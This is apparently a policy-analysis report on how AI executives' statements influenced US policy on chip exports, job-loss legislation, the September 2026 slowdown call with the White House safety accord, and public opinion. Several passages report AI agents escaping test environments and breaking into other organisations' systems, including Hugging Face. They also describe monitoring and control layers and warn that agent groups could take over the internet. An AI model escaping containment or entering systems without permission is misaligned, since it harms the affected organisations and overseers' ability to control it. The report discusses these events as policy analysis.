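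In his Senate testimony, Huang admitted publicly for the first time that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He said he had learned of a government investigation into Megaspeed in 2024, and that Nvidia had put the company on a "no-sell" list in June 2025. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he did not believe Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it thought would divert them. He also repeated his argument that the world should build its AI on American technology.

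Senators used the AI race narrative against Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang when he testified before the Senate Banking Committee. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, said that losing was "not an option" and that profit must never come before patriotism (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of lying to justify his sales. Huang also disclosed that Trump had phoned him twice while he was out of his job, and that Vice President Vance had offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about Huang's return (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

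Smuggling is a problem for both Huang's and Amodei's arguments. Chinese companies' efforts to smuggle in Nvidia's chips suggest that Huawei's are not yet a good substitute, contrary to what Huang implied. But Amodei had thought it would be hard to hide even $10 billion of smuggled chips, and McGuire (2026) reports in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that Megaspeed alone bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. No one has established how many of them reached China, and Huang would not tell the senators how many Megaspeed had received.

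The scandal also explains the November rule better than Amodei's essay does. Lutnick's department was under pressure over reports that it had ignored smuggling, and it said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. The timing also suited Trump, who was about to meet Xi and often threatens China before such meetings, as The Straits Times noted. McGuire, who favours strict controls, expects Congress to pass three measures by the end of the year, including one that would keep Blackwell chips from China for at least 18 months.

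### Verdict

Huang won most of the decisions in 2025, but they led to few chip sales. His argument mainly gave Lutnick a strategic justification for a concession that officials had tied to rare earths. It may also have shaped the design of the policy, through the idea of selling China chips just good enough to discourage it from building its own.

Amodei's argument matched the restrictions of April 2025 and November 2026, but officials had other reasons for both, and there is no sign that they took either measure from him. The evidence about Huawei's output supported him, yet he lost the H20 and H200 decisions to Huang, who could speak to the president. Access mattered more than argument here. It got Huang a hearing and a lower percentage, but it did not prevent the April restriction or win him permission to sell Blackwell. The trade talks best explain why Trump's officials reversed the April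 restriction in July.

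## Have executives' forecasts of job losses produced legislation?

While Amodei was losing the debate over chips in 2025, members of Congress were taking up another of his claims. In an interview published on 28 May 2025, he predicted that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. That would put 17 million to 34 million people out of work in an American labour force of roughly 170 million. He wanted companies and governments to stop "sugar-coating" the prospect, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025).

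### Executives disagree

Some executives went further. Elon Musk had said in 2024 that "probably none of us will have a job". Jim Farley, the head of Ford, which buys AI rather than selling it, predicted that AI would replace half of all white-collar workers, not only those at entry level. Jensen Huang disagreed in the same week as Amodei's interview, saying that people would lose their jobs to somebody who uses AI, not to AI itself. Commercial interest could explain either position, since a forecast of job losses advertises the product and a reassuring one helps keep taxes and regulators away.

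By March 2026 Amodei had stopped giving figures and wrote of "unusually painful" disruption, Fortune (2026) reported, while Sam Altman accused companies of "AI-washing", or blaming AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. In May, *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) described Amodei as changing the narrative. In July Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued that AI had caused no material rise in American unemployment, according to Fortune (2026).

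Meanwhile, others had broadened Amodei's original forecast when repeating it. In March 2026, the Washington news station WTOP (2026) reported that his past statements suggested AI could take over half of all jobs. Legislative staff in California attributed Farley's view about all white-collar workers to Amodei, whom they misnamed "Darius Amodei".

### A hundred million jobs

On 6 October 2025, the staff of Senator Bernie Sanders, the senior minority member of the Senate HELP Committee, which handles labour, published *The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers*, a report on AI and jobs. It quotes Amodei's forecast with its figures, Musk's remark, and an Amazon memo telling employees that the company expected AI to shrink its corporate workforce.

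Sanders's staff got the headline number, nearly 100 million American jobs lost in ten years, from ChatGPT, not from any of the executives. They asked it to go through the federal government's job descriptions and predict which tasks machines could perform. It estimated that machines would replace about nine in ten fast food and counter workers, almost two-thirds of accountants and nearly half of truck drivers. Most of the jobs at the top of its list are in shops, kitchens and warehouses, which Amodei's forecast did not cover. The staff admitted that the analysis had all of ChatGPT's limitations, but two weeks later Bloomberg Law's *States Consider AI-Driven Job Loss Fixes* (2025) repeated the number as Senate Democrats' estimate.

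Sanders's remedies included a 32-hour working week with no loss of pay, a "robot tax" on large corporations, and rules giving workers at least 20% of a large company's stock and 45% of its board seats. He had introduced a bill for the shorter week in March 2024 and campaigned on the stock and board proposals in 2019, so the forecasts gave him another argument for measures he already supported. None of the proposals has become law.

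### "Experts project"

A month after the Sanders report, Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, announced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. It would make major companies and federal agencies tell the Labor Department every quarter how many jobs they had cut because of AI, and the department would publish the results. *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (2025), from Warner's office, quotes Hawley as saying that "experts project" unemployment of up to 10–20% in the next five years.

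Hawley named nobody, but the range and the outer time limit are Amodei's, and few economists were forecasting anything like it. This is much better evidence that he borrowed the forecast than a stock phrase such as "commanding heights" would be. It shows where Hawley found an argument, but not where the senators found the bill's design, and New York had a similar one first. In January 2025, four months before Amodei's interview, Governor Kathy Hochul announced that employers filing the legally required advance notices of mass layoffs would have to disclose whether AI was a reason.

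Warner told one conference that most chief executives were playing down in public the job losses they described to him in private, according to Semafor's *Sen. Warner says job disruptions from AI are a 'hair on fire'*. Several firms told him they were using AI to cut staff, and one law firm had stopped taking first-year associates (Big Technology's *Senator Mark Warner on AI's Risks*). A senator has some reason to publicize what powerful people tell him, and these remarks do not establish what he knew when he wrote the bill. If his account is right, though, executives influenced him more through what they told him privately than through their public forecasts. Warner also noticed Amodei's retreat, telling WTOP, "He stopped saying that." He urged AI executives to temper their public comments, while he himself predicted that unemployment among new graduates would reach 35% within two years,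 as Munis (2026) reported in *New college grad unemployment will spike to 35% in 2 years*. He estimated the current rate at about 9%.

In April 2026 Senator Mark Warner introduced a milder bill with the Republican Ted Budd, the *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which would make disclosure voluntary. A summary from Warner's office (2026) describes AI as "primarily changing the nature of jobs" at present, and lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the bill's supporters. Their support fits their commercial interests, since a voluntary scheme lets each company decide what to reveal, but it is also consistent with Amodei's stated wish for better data.

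Other members of Congress also focused on gathering information. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* counted six bills on AI and jobs in the year to mid-March 2026, mainly about data and training, and questioned whether anyone can reliably attribute a layoff to AI. One, from Republican Jim Banks, would add questions about AI to federal surveys and require employers to disclose AI's role in mass layoffs. The bill had a Senate hearing in July 2026, where experts largely played down mass unemployment, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026). One expert was more worried that AI would disrupt the career paths through which workers gain experience, and another that companies automating the harder parts of jobs would stop developing future managers.

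Representative Sara Jacobs, a Democrat, supports both a commission on the subject and the House version of the Warner-Hawley bill. She cited her constituents, saying she was "constantly hearing from young people who are absolutely terrified", MeriTalk reported. Executives may have contributed to that fear, but she did not mention them.

### What the states passed

California passed the most significant law so far, SB 951, which State Senator Eloise Gómez Reyes wrote and the California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored. The April 2026 analysis by the California Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement, *SB 951* (2026), quotes no executive's forecast. The unions cited about 55,000 layoffs nationwide in 2025 that employers had blamed on AI, and the payments company Block, whose chief executive, Jack Dorsey, had just cut about 40% of the staff. Before the prediction by Anthropic's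 chief executive entered the argument, they also cited the company's research, which found that 43% of Claude use was to automate tasks.

*SB 951* (2026), the July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, opens with layoff counts, then contrasts Farley's and Amodei's views with Huang's without choosing between them. The bill had already passed one house when the analysis was written.

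Bargaining with employers explains more of the bill's final shape. The March version required 90 days' notice when automation eliminated 25 jobs or a quarter of the workforce, whichever was fewer. Business groups wanted the bill to match the state's existing law on mass layoffs, and by June Reyes had accepted 60 days and a threshold of 50 workers. The Assembly committee then proposed adding the AI notice to that law. The Assembly passed the bill 56 to 15, according to LegiScan's *CA SB951* (2026), and Governor Newsom signed it on 30 September. It takes effect in July 2027.

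Connecticut enacted a similar disclosure rule in June 2026, as Giella (2026) reports in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*. In the first year of New York's rule, no employer filed a notice that blamed AI. In August 2026, New York legislators were urging Hochul to sign a broader reporting bill, the AI Labor Information Act (New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026)).

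### Amodei's remedies

In a June 2026 essay that also called for mandatory testing of frontier models, Amodei set out how governments should respond to job losses. His first proposal was better official statistics on those losses. His second was incentives to keep people in work, such as tax breaks for employers who avoid layoffs, training grants, and wage insurance, which pays people the difference when they have to take a lower-paid job. He thought governments should accept the inefficiency of such schemes because AI's productivity gains would probably pay for it.

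The third proposal applies if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour. In that case, Amodei favours long-term income support, such as a universal basic income financed by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax (*Policy on the AI Exponential*). He also mentions universal capital accounts, which would give everyone a share of investment returns. Anthropic published a companion framework that matches remedies to the level of unemployment. At 10%, for instance, the priority would be more generous unemployment insurance (Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*). The company also committed $200 million, though Fortune (2026) found few details of how it would spend the money.

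Several politicians have proposed measures like those in the essay, but most of them had the idea first. Newsom was talking about "universal basic capital" and wage replacement in May 2026, and two days later he ordered state agencies to study how to protect displaced workers. The House draft of the Great American AI Act, which includes provisions on layoffs and labour-market monitoring, came out on 4 June, days before the essay. Congress created a limited form of wage insurance in 2002 for older workers who lost jobs to foreign trade.

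The closest match is Senator Mark Kelly's bill of September 2026, which would make the AI industry pay for an "AI Horizon Fund" for training and a stronger safety net. *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), from Kelly's office, includes endorsements from the presidents of the Teamsters and the American Federation of Teachers. Kelly had proposed a fund of that name a year earlier, so the essay was not its source. Amodei suggested a levy on AI revenue in his May 2025 interview, before Kelly's plan, so he could have influenced it, but there is no sign that Kelly took the idea from him.

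In October Senator Ron Wyden proposed extending unemployment benefits to 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5%. Blake (2026) quotes him on "the looming fear of AI job losses" in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*. His bill resembles Anthropic's 10% scenario, but he and Senator Michael Bennet, a co-sponsor, had proposed overhauling the unemployment benefits system in 2021, after the pandemic exposed its weaknesses.

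Other companies have mostly backed bills that were already in Congress. Google endorsed several bipartisan bills, and on 11 June it endorsed eight more proposals to expand training and support workers.

| Measure | What its supporters cited | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New York's layoff notices, 2025 | Announced before Amodei's forecast | In force; no employer named AI in the first year |
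| Sanders report, October 2025 | Amodei, Musk, Amazon and an estimate by ChatGPT | Main proposals not enacted |
| Warner-Hawley bill, November 2025 | "Experts", with Amodei's figures | Pending; House version introduced in June 2026 |
| Banks bill, December 2025 | Gaps in labour statistics | Pending after a hearing |
| Warner-Budd bill, April 2026 | Changing jobs and a lack of data | Pending |
| Connecticut's law, June 2026 | Inaction in Washington | In force since October |
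| California's SB 951, September 2026 | Layoffs, and later Farley and Amodei | Signed; takes effect in July 2027 |
| Kelly bill, September 2026 | The industry's duty to displaced workers | Pending |
| Wyden bill, October 2026 | Workers' fear of AI | Pending |

The pending federal bills will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027, and their sponsors would have to start again.

### Forecasts or layoffs?

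This activity sped up after Amodei stopped giving numbers, when it should have slowed if the forecasts were driving it. Employers blamed AI for 142,393 job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, up from 54,694 in the same period of 2025, according to a count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas that Giella reports. The timing of the second wave of bills, in 2026, therefore matches the layoffs better than the forecasts.

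It is harder to tell whether forecasts led to the first wave of bills. Challenger counted 153,074 job cuts for all reasons in October 2025, nearly three times September's total, and Representative Foushee's office (2025) used that figure to argue for retraining. But the firm published it the day after Warner and Hawley announced their bill. Amazon and others had announced large cuts before the bill, so the senators did not have to rely on a forecast, though Hawley quoted one.

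Counts of layoffs attributed to AI also depend partly on how executives explain the cuts. In a survey of 1,000 hiring managers cited by the California Assembly committee's staff, 59% admitted emphasising AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders". An employer who blames AI in a press release but not in a legal notice, as seems to have happened in New York, may be exaggerating in the press release or evading the rule in the notice. When Dorsey cut his staff and credited AI, he gave the unions both actual layoffs and an executive's account of their cause.

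Even taken at face value, the 2026 cuts amount to less than 0.1 per cent of the labour force. Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center told the July hearing that the evidence on young workers in exposed fields pointed more to slower hiring than to layoffs, and that some of the slowdown may have begun before the main generative models were released. Amodei's forecast runs to 2030 and could still come true. So far, specific layoffs and voters' fears have prompted legislators to prepare for mass unemployment that has not happened.

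### Verdict

Amodei's forecast drew attention in Washington in 2025, when Hawley repeated its figures and Sanders's staff quoted it by name. It also gave Sanders a justification for measures he already wanted. It had little effect on the design of policy, because New York had required disclosure before Amodei spoke, and unions and employers negotiated California's version.

No federal law has followed executives' forecasts of job losses. The state laws that passed require employers to report job losses but don't prevent them or compensate anyone for them. Of the remedies Amodei proposed, legislators have acted mainly on collecting better data, which is the cheapest and which they were already pursuing.

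## Did the September 2026 call to slow AI development change American policy?

In the same essay as his plan for job losses, Amodei asked the government to test the most capable AI models and block the dangerous ones. By September 2026 he wanted the whole industry to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI, two of Anthropic's main competitors, said they agreed. Seventeen days later, six companies signed a safety accord with President Trump at the White House. The accord contains no commitment to slow down, although its timing suggests that the call worked.

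### From testing to slowing down

In 2025 Anthropic supported laws that required developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Amodei explained in June 2026 that he had not asked for stronger rules because rules written too early could create pointless work and still miss the real dangers. He thought the cyberattack abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model now justified stronger rules.

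Amodei used aviation as his example because regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. Under his proposal, a qualified third party would have to test any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three dangers worse. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the model, subject to protections against political favouritism. Companies would also have to report safety incidents promptly. Amodei thought AI might eventually need rules more like those for nuclear materials, but he advised against going further than the evidence supported.

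Calls to slow AI development began before September. According to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, Anthropic called in early June for developers to slow or suspend their work, and in late July Altman said developers might have to slow down voluntarily so that society could catch up. That month 1,134 employees of AI companies, including Amodei, signed a letter asking the government to build the means to pace development. Also in July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. In early August the government introduced a voluntary security review for advanced models before their release, but left unclear how the review would work.

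On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had trained models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced he was leaving the industry. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". In the same few days OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements, and its chief scientist said no laboratory had solved alignment (making AI do what people intend) well enough to keep scaling at full speed.

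Amodei published his essay on 12 September. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Altman also agreed and promised that OpenAI would accept similar outside oversight.

### Three steps

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gives two reasons for his change of mind. The first was that AI had been speeding up its own development (recursive self-improvement) since roughly the summer, and he feared that this could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, which did little damage, but he thought a more capable group of agents with the same faults could be catastrophic. He warned that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers.

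He had seen little point in the six-month pause that campaigners asked for in 2023. The models of that time could hardly deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack, so trying to fix such faults in them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In 2026 researchers had real misbehaviour to examine, and he believed that spending an extra year or two on safety work would greatly reduce the danger. Companies would keep training models, but more slowly.

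A company that slows down alone may fall behind, so the plan has to bring in its competitors. Anthropic could take the first step alone, by giving a team of outside evaluators the same kind of continuous access its employees have, so that they could check its training as well as its finished models, and report incidents. According to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom some bank regulators place inside banks. He wanted governments to require other frontier companies to give evaluators the same access. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported that Anthropic's commitment had no end date.

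In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Competitors who agree to improve their products more slowly risk breaking antitrust law. Amodei therefore asked Washington for a waiver, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026). The last step was to coordinate with authoritarian governments, above all China's, to the extent that their compliance could be verified.

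Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown. Other critics shared some of the essay's concerns but distrusted the man raising them. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agreed that commercial competition made the dangers worse but questioned whether the industry should police itself, especially on the advice of a man whose company was leading the race and preparing to sell shares. *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026) said that officials could use existing laws. Karpf's objection is only partly fair to the essay, which asked the government to impose the first step and support the second. It applies much better to what the White House did next.

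### "Whoever wins AI wins"

Trump dismissed fears of extinction on 10 September, two days before the essay came out. On 13 September, at his golf course in Ireland, he told reporters that "very negative forces" were bringing up things about AI that "won't happen". He conceded that "we could put guardrails", but said the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI wins". The next day he called efforts to limit the technology a "conspiracy", according to Associated Press' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026).

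Amodei had tried to preempt this reply by arguing that the companies could slow down together without giving up America's lead. Altman went further and said that no amount of competitive pressure on America could justify recklessness. But Trump was using an argument that the industry itself had made to officials for years, that delay would hand victory to China. Altman had made it in the Senate only 16 months earlier.

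### The accord

On 29 September Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson met the executives at the White House. Trump, Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI signed a single page of commitments.

Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of controls. They should monitor their models for dangerous abilities and misbehaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check it again, and make an independent committee of the board responsible for the whole system. The wording quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) is broad and leaves each company to decide what counts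 as a robust control.

| What Amodei asked for | What the accord contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Slower progress, with limits on its rate | No limit | Dropped |
| Outside evaluators with continuous, employee-like access | An external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work | Weakened |
| Common safety standards | Regular meetings to establish standards and best practices | Kept as a promise to work on them |
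| A government that requires safeguards and helps companies coordinate | A suggestion that future laws or regulations "may make sense" | Postponed |
| Mandatory tests and a power to block models (June essay) | Internal controls, with no legal penalty for failure | Dropped |
| Coordination with China | Nothing | Left to diplomacy |

The accord dropped the slowdown and any government power to enforce a safeguard. Less obviously, it also replaced evaluators working inside the company with auditors who visit occasionally. Visiting auditors see what the company has prepared, while evaluators who work there may notice problems that nobody meant to show them. The board committee receives the auditors' reports, but nobody has to send them to the government.

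*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's adviser, treated it as finished. In November, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the accord had "advocated similar steps" to his proposal for embedded evaluators. That is a generous reading, and Amodei had reason to present the accord as progress because he had signed it.

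There is little evidence that Amodei influenced the accord's design. Large listed companies already use management controls, an internal audit team, an outside auditor and a board committee to check their accounts, so the drafters didn't need his essay to think of them. Some companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports Zuckerberg's statement that the leaders drafted the principles themselves. If so, industry leaders wrote a national safety policy, but the public call shaped its content much less than the negotiation among the signatories did. Zuckerberg had just opposed a limit on the speed of AI development and was unlikely to sign an accord that included one.

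Trump called the accord "morally binding" and expected the companies to police one another, because their businesses would suffer if something went wrong. Competitors have a motive to expose each other's failures, but they can only expose the ones they know about. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that self-policing deserved so much faith after the recent hacking incidents. His colleague Shri Narayanan thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom that innovation needs, including innovation in safety.

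Trump did adopt the industry's vocabulary that day. The White House's executive order *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Amodei uses the term for something that people might fail to control, while Trump used it for a technology he promised never to "stifle".

### The Super Intelligence Force

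Trump also said that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). CBS News had earlier reported that Jay Clayton, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, was likely to become Trump's AI czar.

The force could bring back part of what the accord left out. By late October it was developing a process for companies to report incidents, which Amodei had requested in June and OpenAI in September. Officials may not have taken the idea from either, because learning late about several incidents had given them their own reason to want such a process. Companies complained that the administration's procedure was not straightforward.

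The American and Chinese governments also took a small step towards the third part of Amodei's plan. During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. Amodei applauded the agreement. Such a channel lets governments talk after something has gone wrong, but it doesn't commit either of them to slow AI development. Trump said he hadn't wanted to do anything with China, "because we're leading".

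### Congress hears the call

On the evening of 12 September, a few hours after the essay appeared, Senate Majority Leader John Thune spoke with the Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar about a "path forward" for AI legislation. Thune wanted to guard against the most serious threats without harming America's position in the AI race. The two senators were already working on the legislation, so the essay at most raised its priority.

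House Democrats scheduled a private meeting on AI, and Bernie Sanders arranged a briefing for senators. The week before the essay, Josh Hawley had opened an investigation into OpenAI's break-in. Other members doubted that Congress could pass anything. Rick Scott, a Republican, asked whether his colleagues had even managed to pass a budget. Mark Warner said Congress never acts "until we have a holy heck moment". On 14 September, Basu (2026) wrote in *Washington's AI paralysis* that federal agreement was almost unimaginable that year.

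The companies disagreed about legislation. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) found that OpenAI was the most supportive of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups were sceptical because the talks might end in self-policing. So the executives agreed that the industry should slow down but disagreed about who should make it do so. Speaker Johnson preferred a "partnership" with the companies.

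Senator John Kennedy planned to offer a measure that would require developers to be able to shut down their systems. It needed unanimous consent, which is the quickest way to pass a bill but allows any senator to block it. One senator's objection stopped a bill on safety reviews.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In mid-October Politico published a draft AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft was weaker than Amodei's June proposal in at least two ways. He had wanted the government to authorise and inspect private evaluators, but the draft would not require them to have a licence. He had also wanted officials to be able to block a model based on an outside assessment. The Next Web reported that under the draft, officials would first have to show a court that a catastrophe was imminent. Safety advocates thought the main bill already before Congress was stronger.

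Two other provisions in the draft drew criticism. One defined an AI catastrophe as one that caused at least 50 deaths. This was less unusual than the reaction implied, since California and other states had already put death thresholds into their laws. The other would have overridden some state laws, which was harder to explain because Anthropic had generally opposed federal preemption. Anthropic said that the wording of this clause was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, and its head of public affairs withdrew parts of the bill.

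In the leaked draft, Anthropic asked legislators for less than its chief executive, Amodei, had called for in his essays. A leaked private draft is unusually useful for judging a public claim because it shows what a company will settle for. Anthropic may have judged that Congress would pass nothing stronger, or it may have preferred a weaker law, and the draft alone doesn't show which. Either way, a legislator who wanted to enact what Amodei had called for in public would have needed a different text.

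### "Please shut up"

On 24 October, Curi (2026) reported in *Washington's message to AI execs* that people close to the White House and Congress were tired of the warnings. The Axios article, whose full headline ended with "please shut up", said they saw AI leaders as a political liability and wanted them to build their products safely and talk less.

Republican Senator John Curtis found it hard to imagine a group "more out of touch with everyday Americans". Bernie Moreno, also a Republican, had written to Amodei to complain about his "panic-inducing commentary". Some Democrats were hostile for other reasons. Representative Ro Khanna said nobody could trust billionaires to keep people safe, and Senator Chris Murphy wanted his party to attack the industry over its political money and data centres. Lawmakers also complained that executives promised prosperity and warned of doom, sometimes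 in the same appearance.

Anthropic's conduct made this worse. When Amodei visited the White House in late September, he didn't tell officials about incidents in which Anthropic's models had affected government websites. The company informed them on 8 October and published an account on its blog the next evening. "They were hiding the ball," one official told Curi. Anthropic replied that it had briefed the White House and the affected agencies once its reviews were complete. The accord didn't require earlier disclosure, which is an argument for the outside reporting in Amodei's own plan.

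Several of the harshest critics in the article are anonymous, and some belong to an administration that had disliked Anthropic for a year. Their irritation is still evidence about influence, because attention can hurt a proposal if officials come to associate it with a speaker they distrust. Khanna and Murphy both wanted tougher rules but did not want them to come from a chief executive.

### Three bills in December

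By 4 December, Congress had three major proposals on frontier AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to a comparison of the bills that Hashim and colleagues published that day.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, which is close to both Amodei's June proposal and the licence that Altman suggested in 2023. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm other people. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start,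 but Amodei fears what agents could do within a year.

The SAFE AI Act is the best evidence that the September essay affected the design of a measure. The Act combines resident evaluators with a speed limit, a much rarer proposal than audits or licences, and Amodei had asked for both. In November he also included both in his five principles for legislation, along with risk assessments, tests and audits, and a more general duty to pace development. However, the two features could have come from elsewhere. Banking law has long provided a model for resident supervisors, and employees had asked for ways to pace development in their July letter, before Amodei campaigned for it. The drafters also chose government evaluators, where he had proposed independent third parties, and added a liability rule that any company was unlikely to request. A draft from before 12 September with the same two features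 would be strong evidence against his influence.

None of these proposals is law, and the most important change may have taken place outside Congress. If the Trump administration already requires approval in practice, as Hashim and colleagues believe, the government has gained some of the power Amodei asked for in June, without a statute to define or limit it. But the voluntary reviews began in August, before the essay, and Amodei had credited Trump in June with an executive order that slightly enlarged the government's role.

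### Incidents and an election

The summer's incidents would explain much of this even if no essay had appeared. Besides OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got from a test environment onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta had disclosed a similar failure. If these incidents drove the response, officials should have started acting before 12 September, and they did, with the August reviews and Hawley's investigation. The measures should also address similar incidents, and one of the most specific commitments in the accord does. In the wording that Free Press Journal quotes, companies promise to keep their models from hacking into systems or entering them in unintended ways.

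But the break-in happened in July, more than two months before the accord. Amodei's essay might have helped to bring the executives to the White House, but so might Coxon's resignation or Anthropic's disclosure of another incident on about 10 September. The three events came too close together to separate their effects by date. The essay also served partly to publicise the incidents, since Amodei told readers not to dismiss the Hugging Face attack as one company's failure. The attack strengthened his case, and the essay might have helped more politicians understand why a break-in that hurt nobody mattered.

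Trump met the executives five weeks before the midterm elections. A president worried about voters would want a visible promise of safety that did not slow investment, and the accord suits that purpose better than it suits Amodei's. An Associated Press report carried by NPR described the meeting as an attempt to address Americans' fears of the technology. Trump also said that the executives had agreed to give more money to schools near data centres or reduce energy costs, and he predicted that data centres would become "very popular". These concessions addressed a complaint that voters in both parties' districts were already making and were unrelated to the pace of frontier AI development.

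After the election, Democrats could expect to control the House, which helps explain why the December bills were tougher than Anthropic's draft. It doesn't explain why one of them included a limit on the growth of AI capabilities, since voters angry about electricity costs had not asked for that.

Trump's preferences explain what the accord left out. He wanted fast growth and light regulation both before and after Amodei wrote the essay, and the companies gave him a document that required neither a new law nor slower development.

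### Verdict

The September 2026 call drew a lot of attention, especially in Congress, where Thune returned to a bill within hours. Incidents and public anger were already pushing politicians to respond, and by late October some of the attention had become hostile.

The September 2026 call had little effect on the design of the White House accord, which uses ordinary auditors in place of the evaluators Amodei proposed and omits his slowdown. The call probably had more influence on the SAFE AI Act, which is still a draft. It had little effect on how the government justified its policy, because Trump rejected the warning and defended self-policing with the older argument about China.

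The companies changed more than the government did. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by November and OpenAI had promised to admit them, though OpenAI paused training more because of its own incidents than because of the call. As of early December, no federal law requires any company to admit evaluators or pause training.

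## Do leaders' statements move public opinion and lawmakers' language?

When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, Senate leaders were discussing AI legislation within hours, before he could have changed many voters' minds. Industry leaders may also affect law more slowly, by changing what the public fears or which words legislators use. These effects are easier to measure than influence on a single bill, because researchers can show a message to some people and not to others, or compare the language companies and legislators use.

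### Does fear of extinction crowd out other fears?

In 2023 critics said the extinction warnings distracted people from harms AI was already causing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. An editorial in the journal Nature called such narratives "fearmongering". *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial and disputes it.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this charge in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in all, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. One group read five news headlines about AI catastrophes, another read headlines about immediate harms, a third read headlines about benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ only in content. Participants then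 rated various harms and benefits of AI.

The catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they slightly increased it. Even people who had just read about catastrophes thought immediate harms were more likely than catastrophes.

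The second experiment produced one contrary result, in which people who read about catastrophes rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and testing that many at the usual 5% threshold would produce three or four false positives even if the headlines had no effect. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed significance, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it.

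The participants came from Prolific, a recruitment site for online studies, and read headlines rather than a chief executive's speech. A few headlines can't reproduce years of news coverage. People can worry about two dangers at once, but a committee with time for one hearing has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, therefore counts the experiments as evidence that the warnings don't distract individuals, but leaves open whether they distract institutions.

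### The distraction argument

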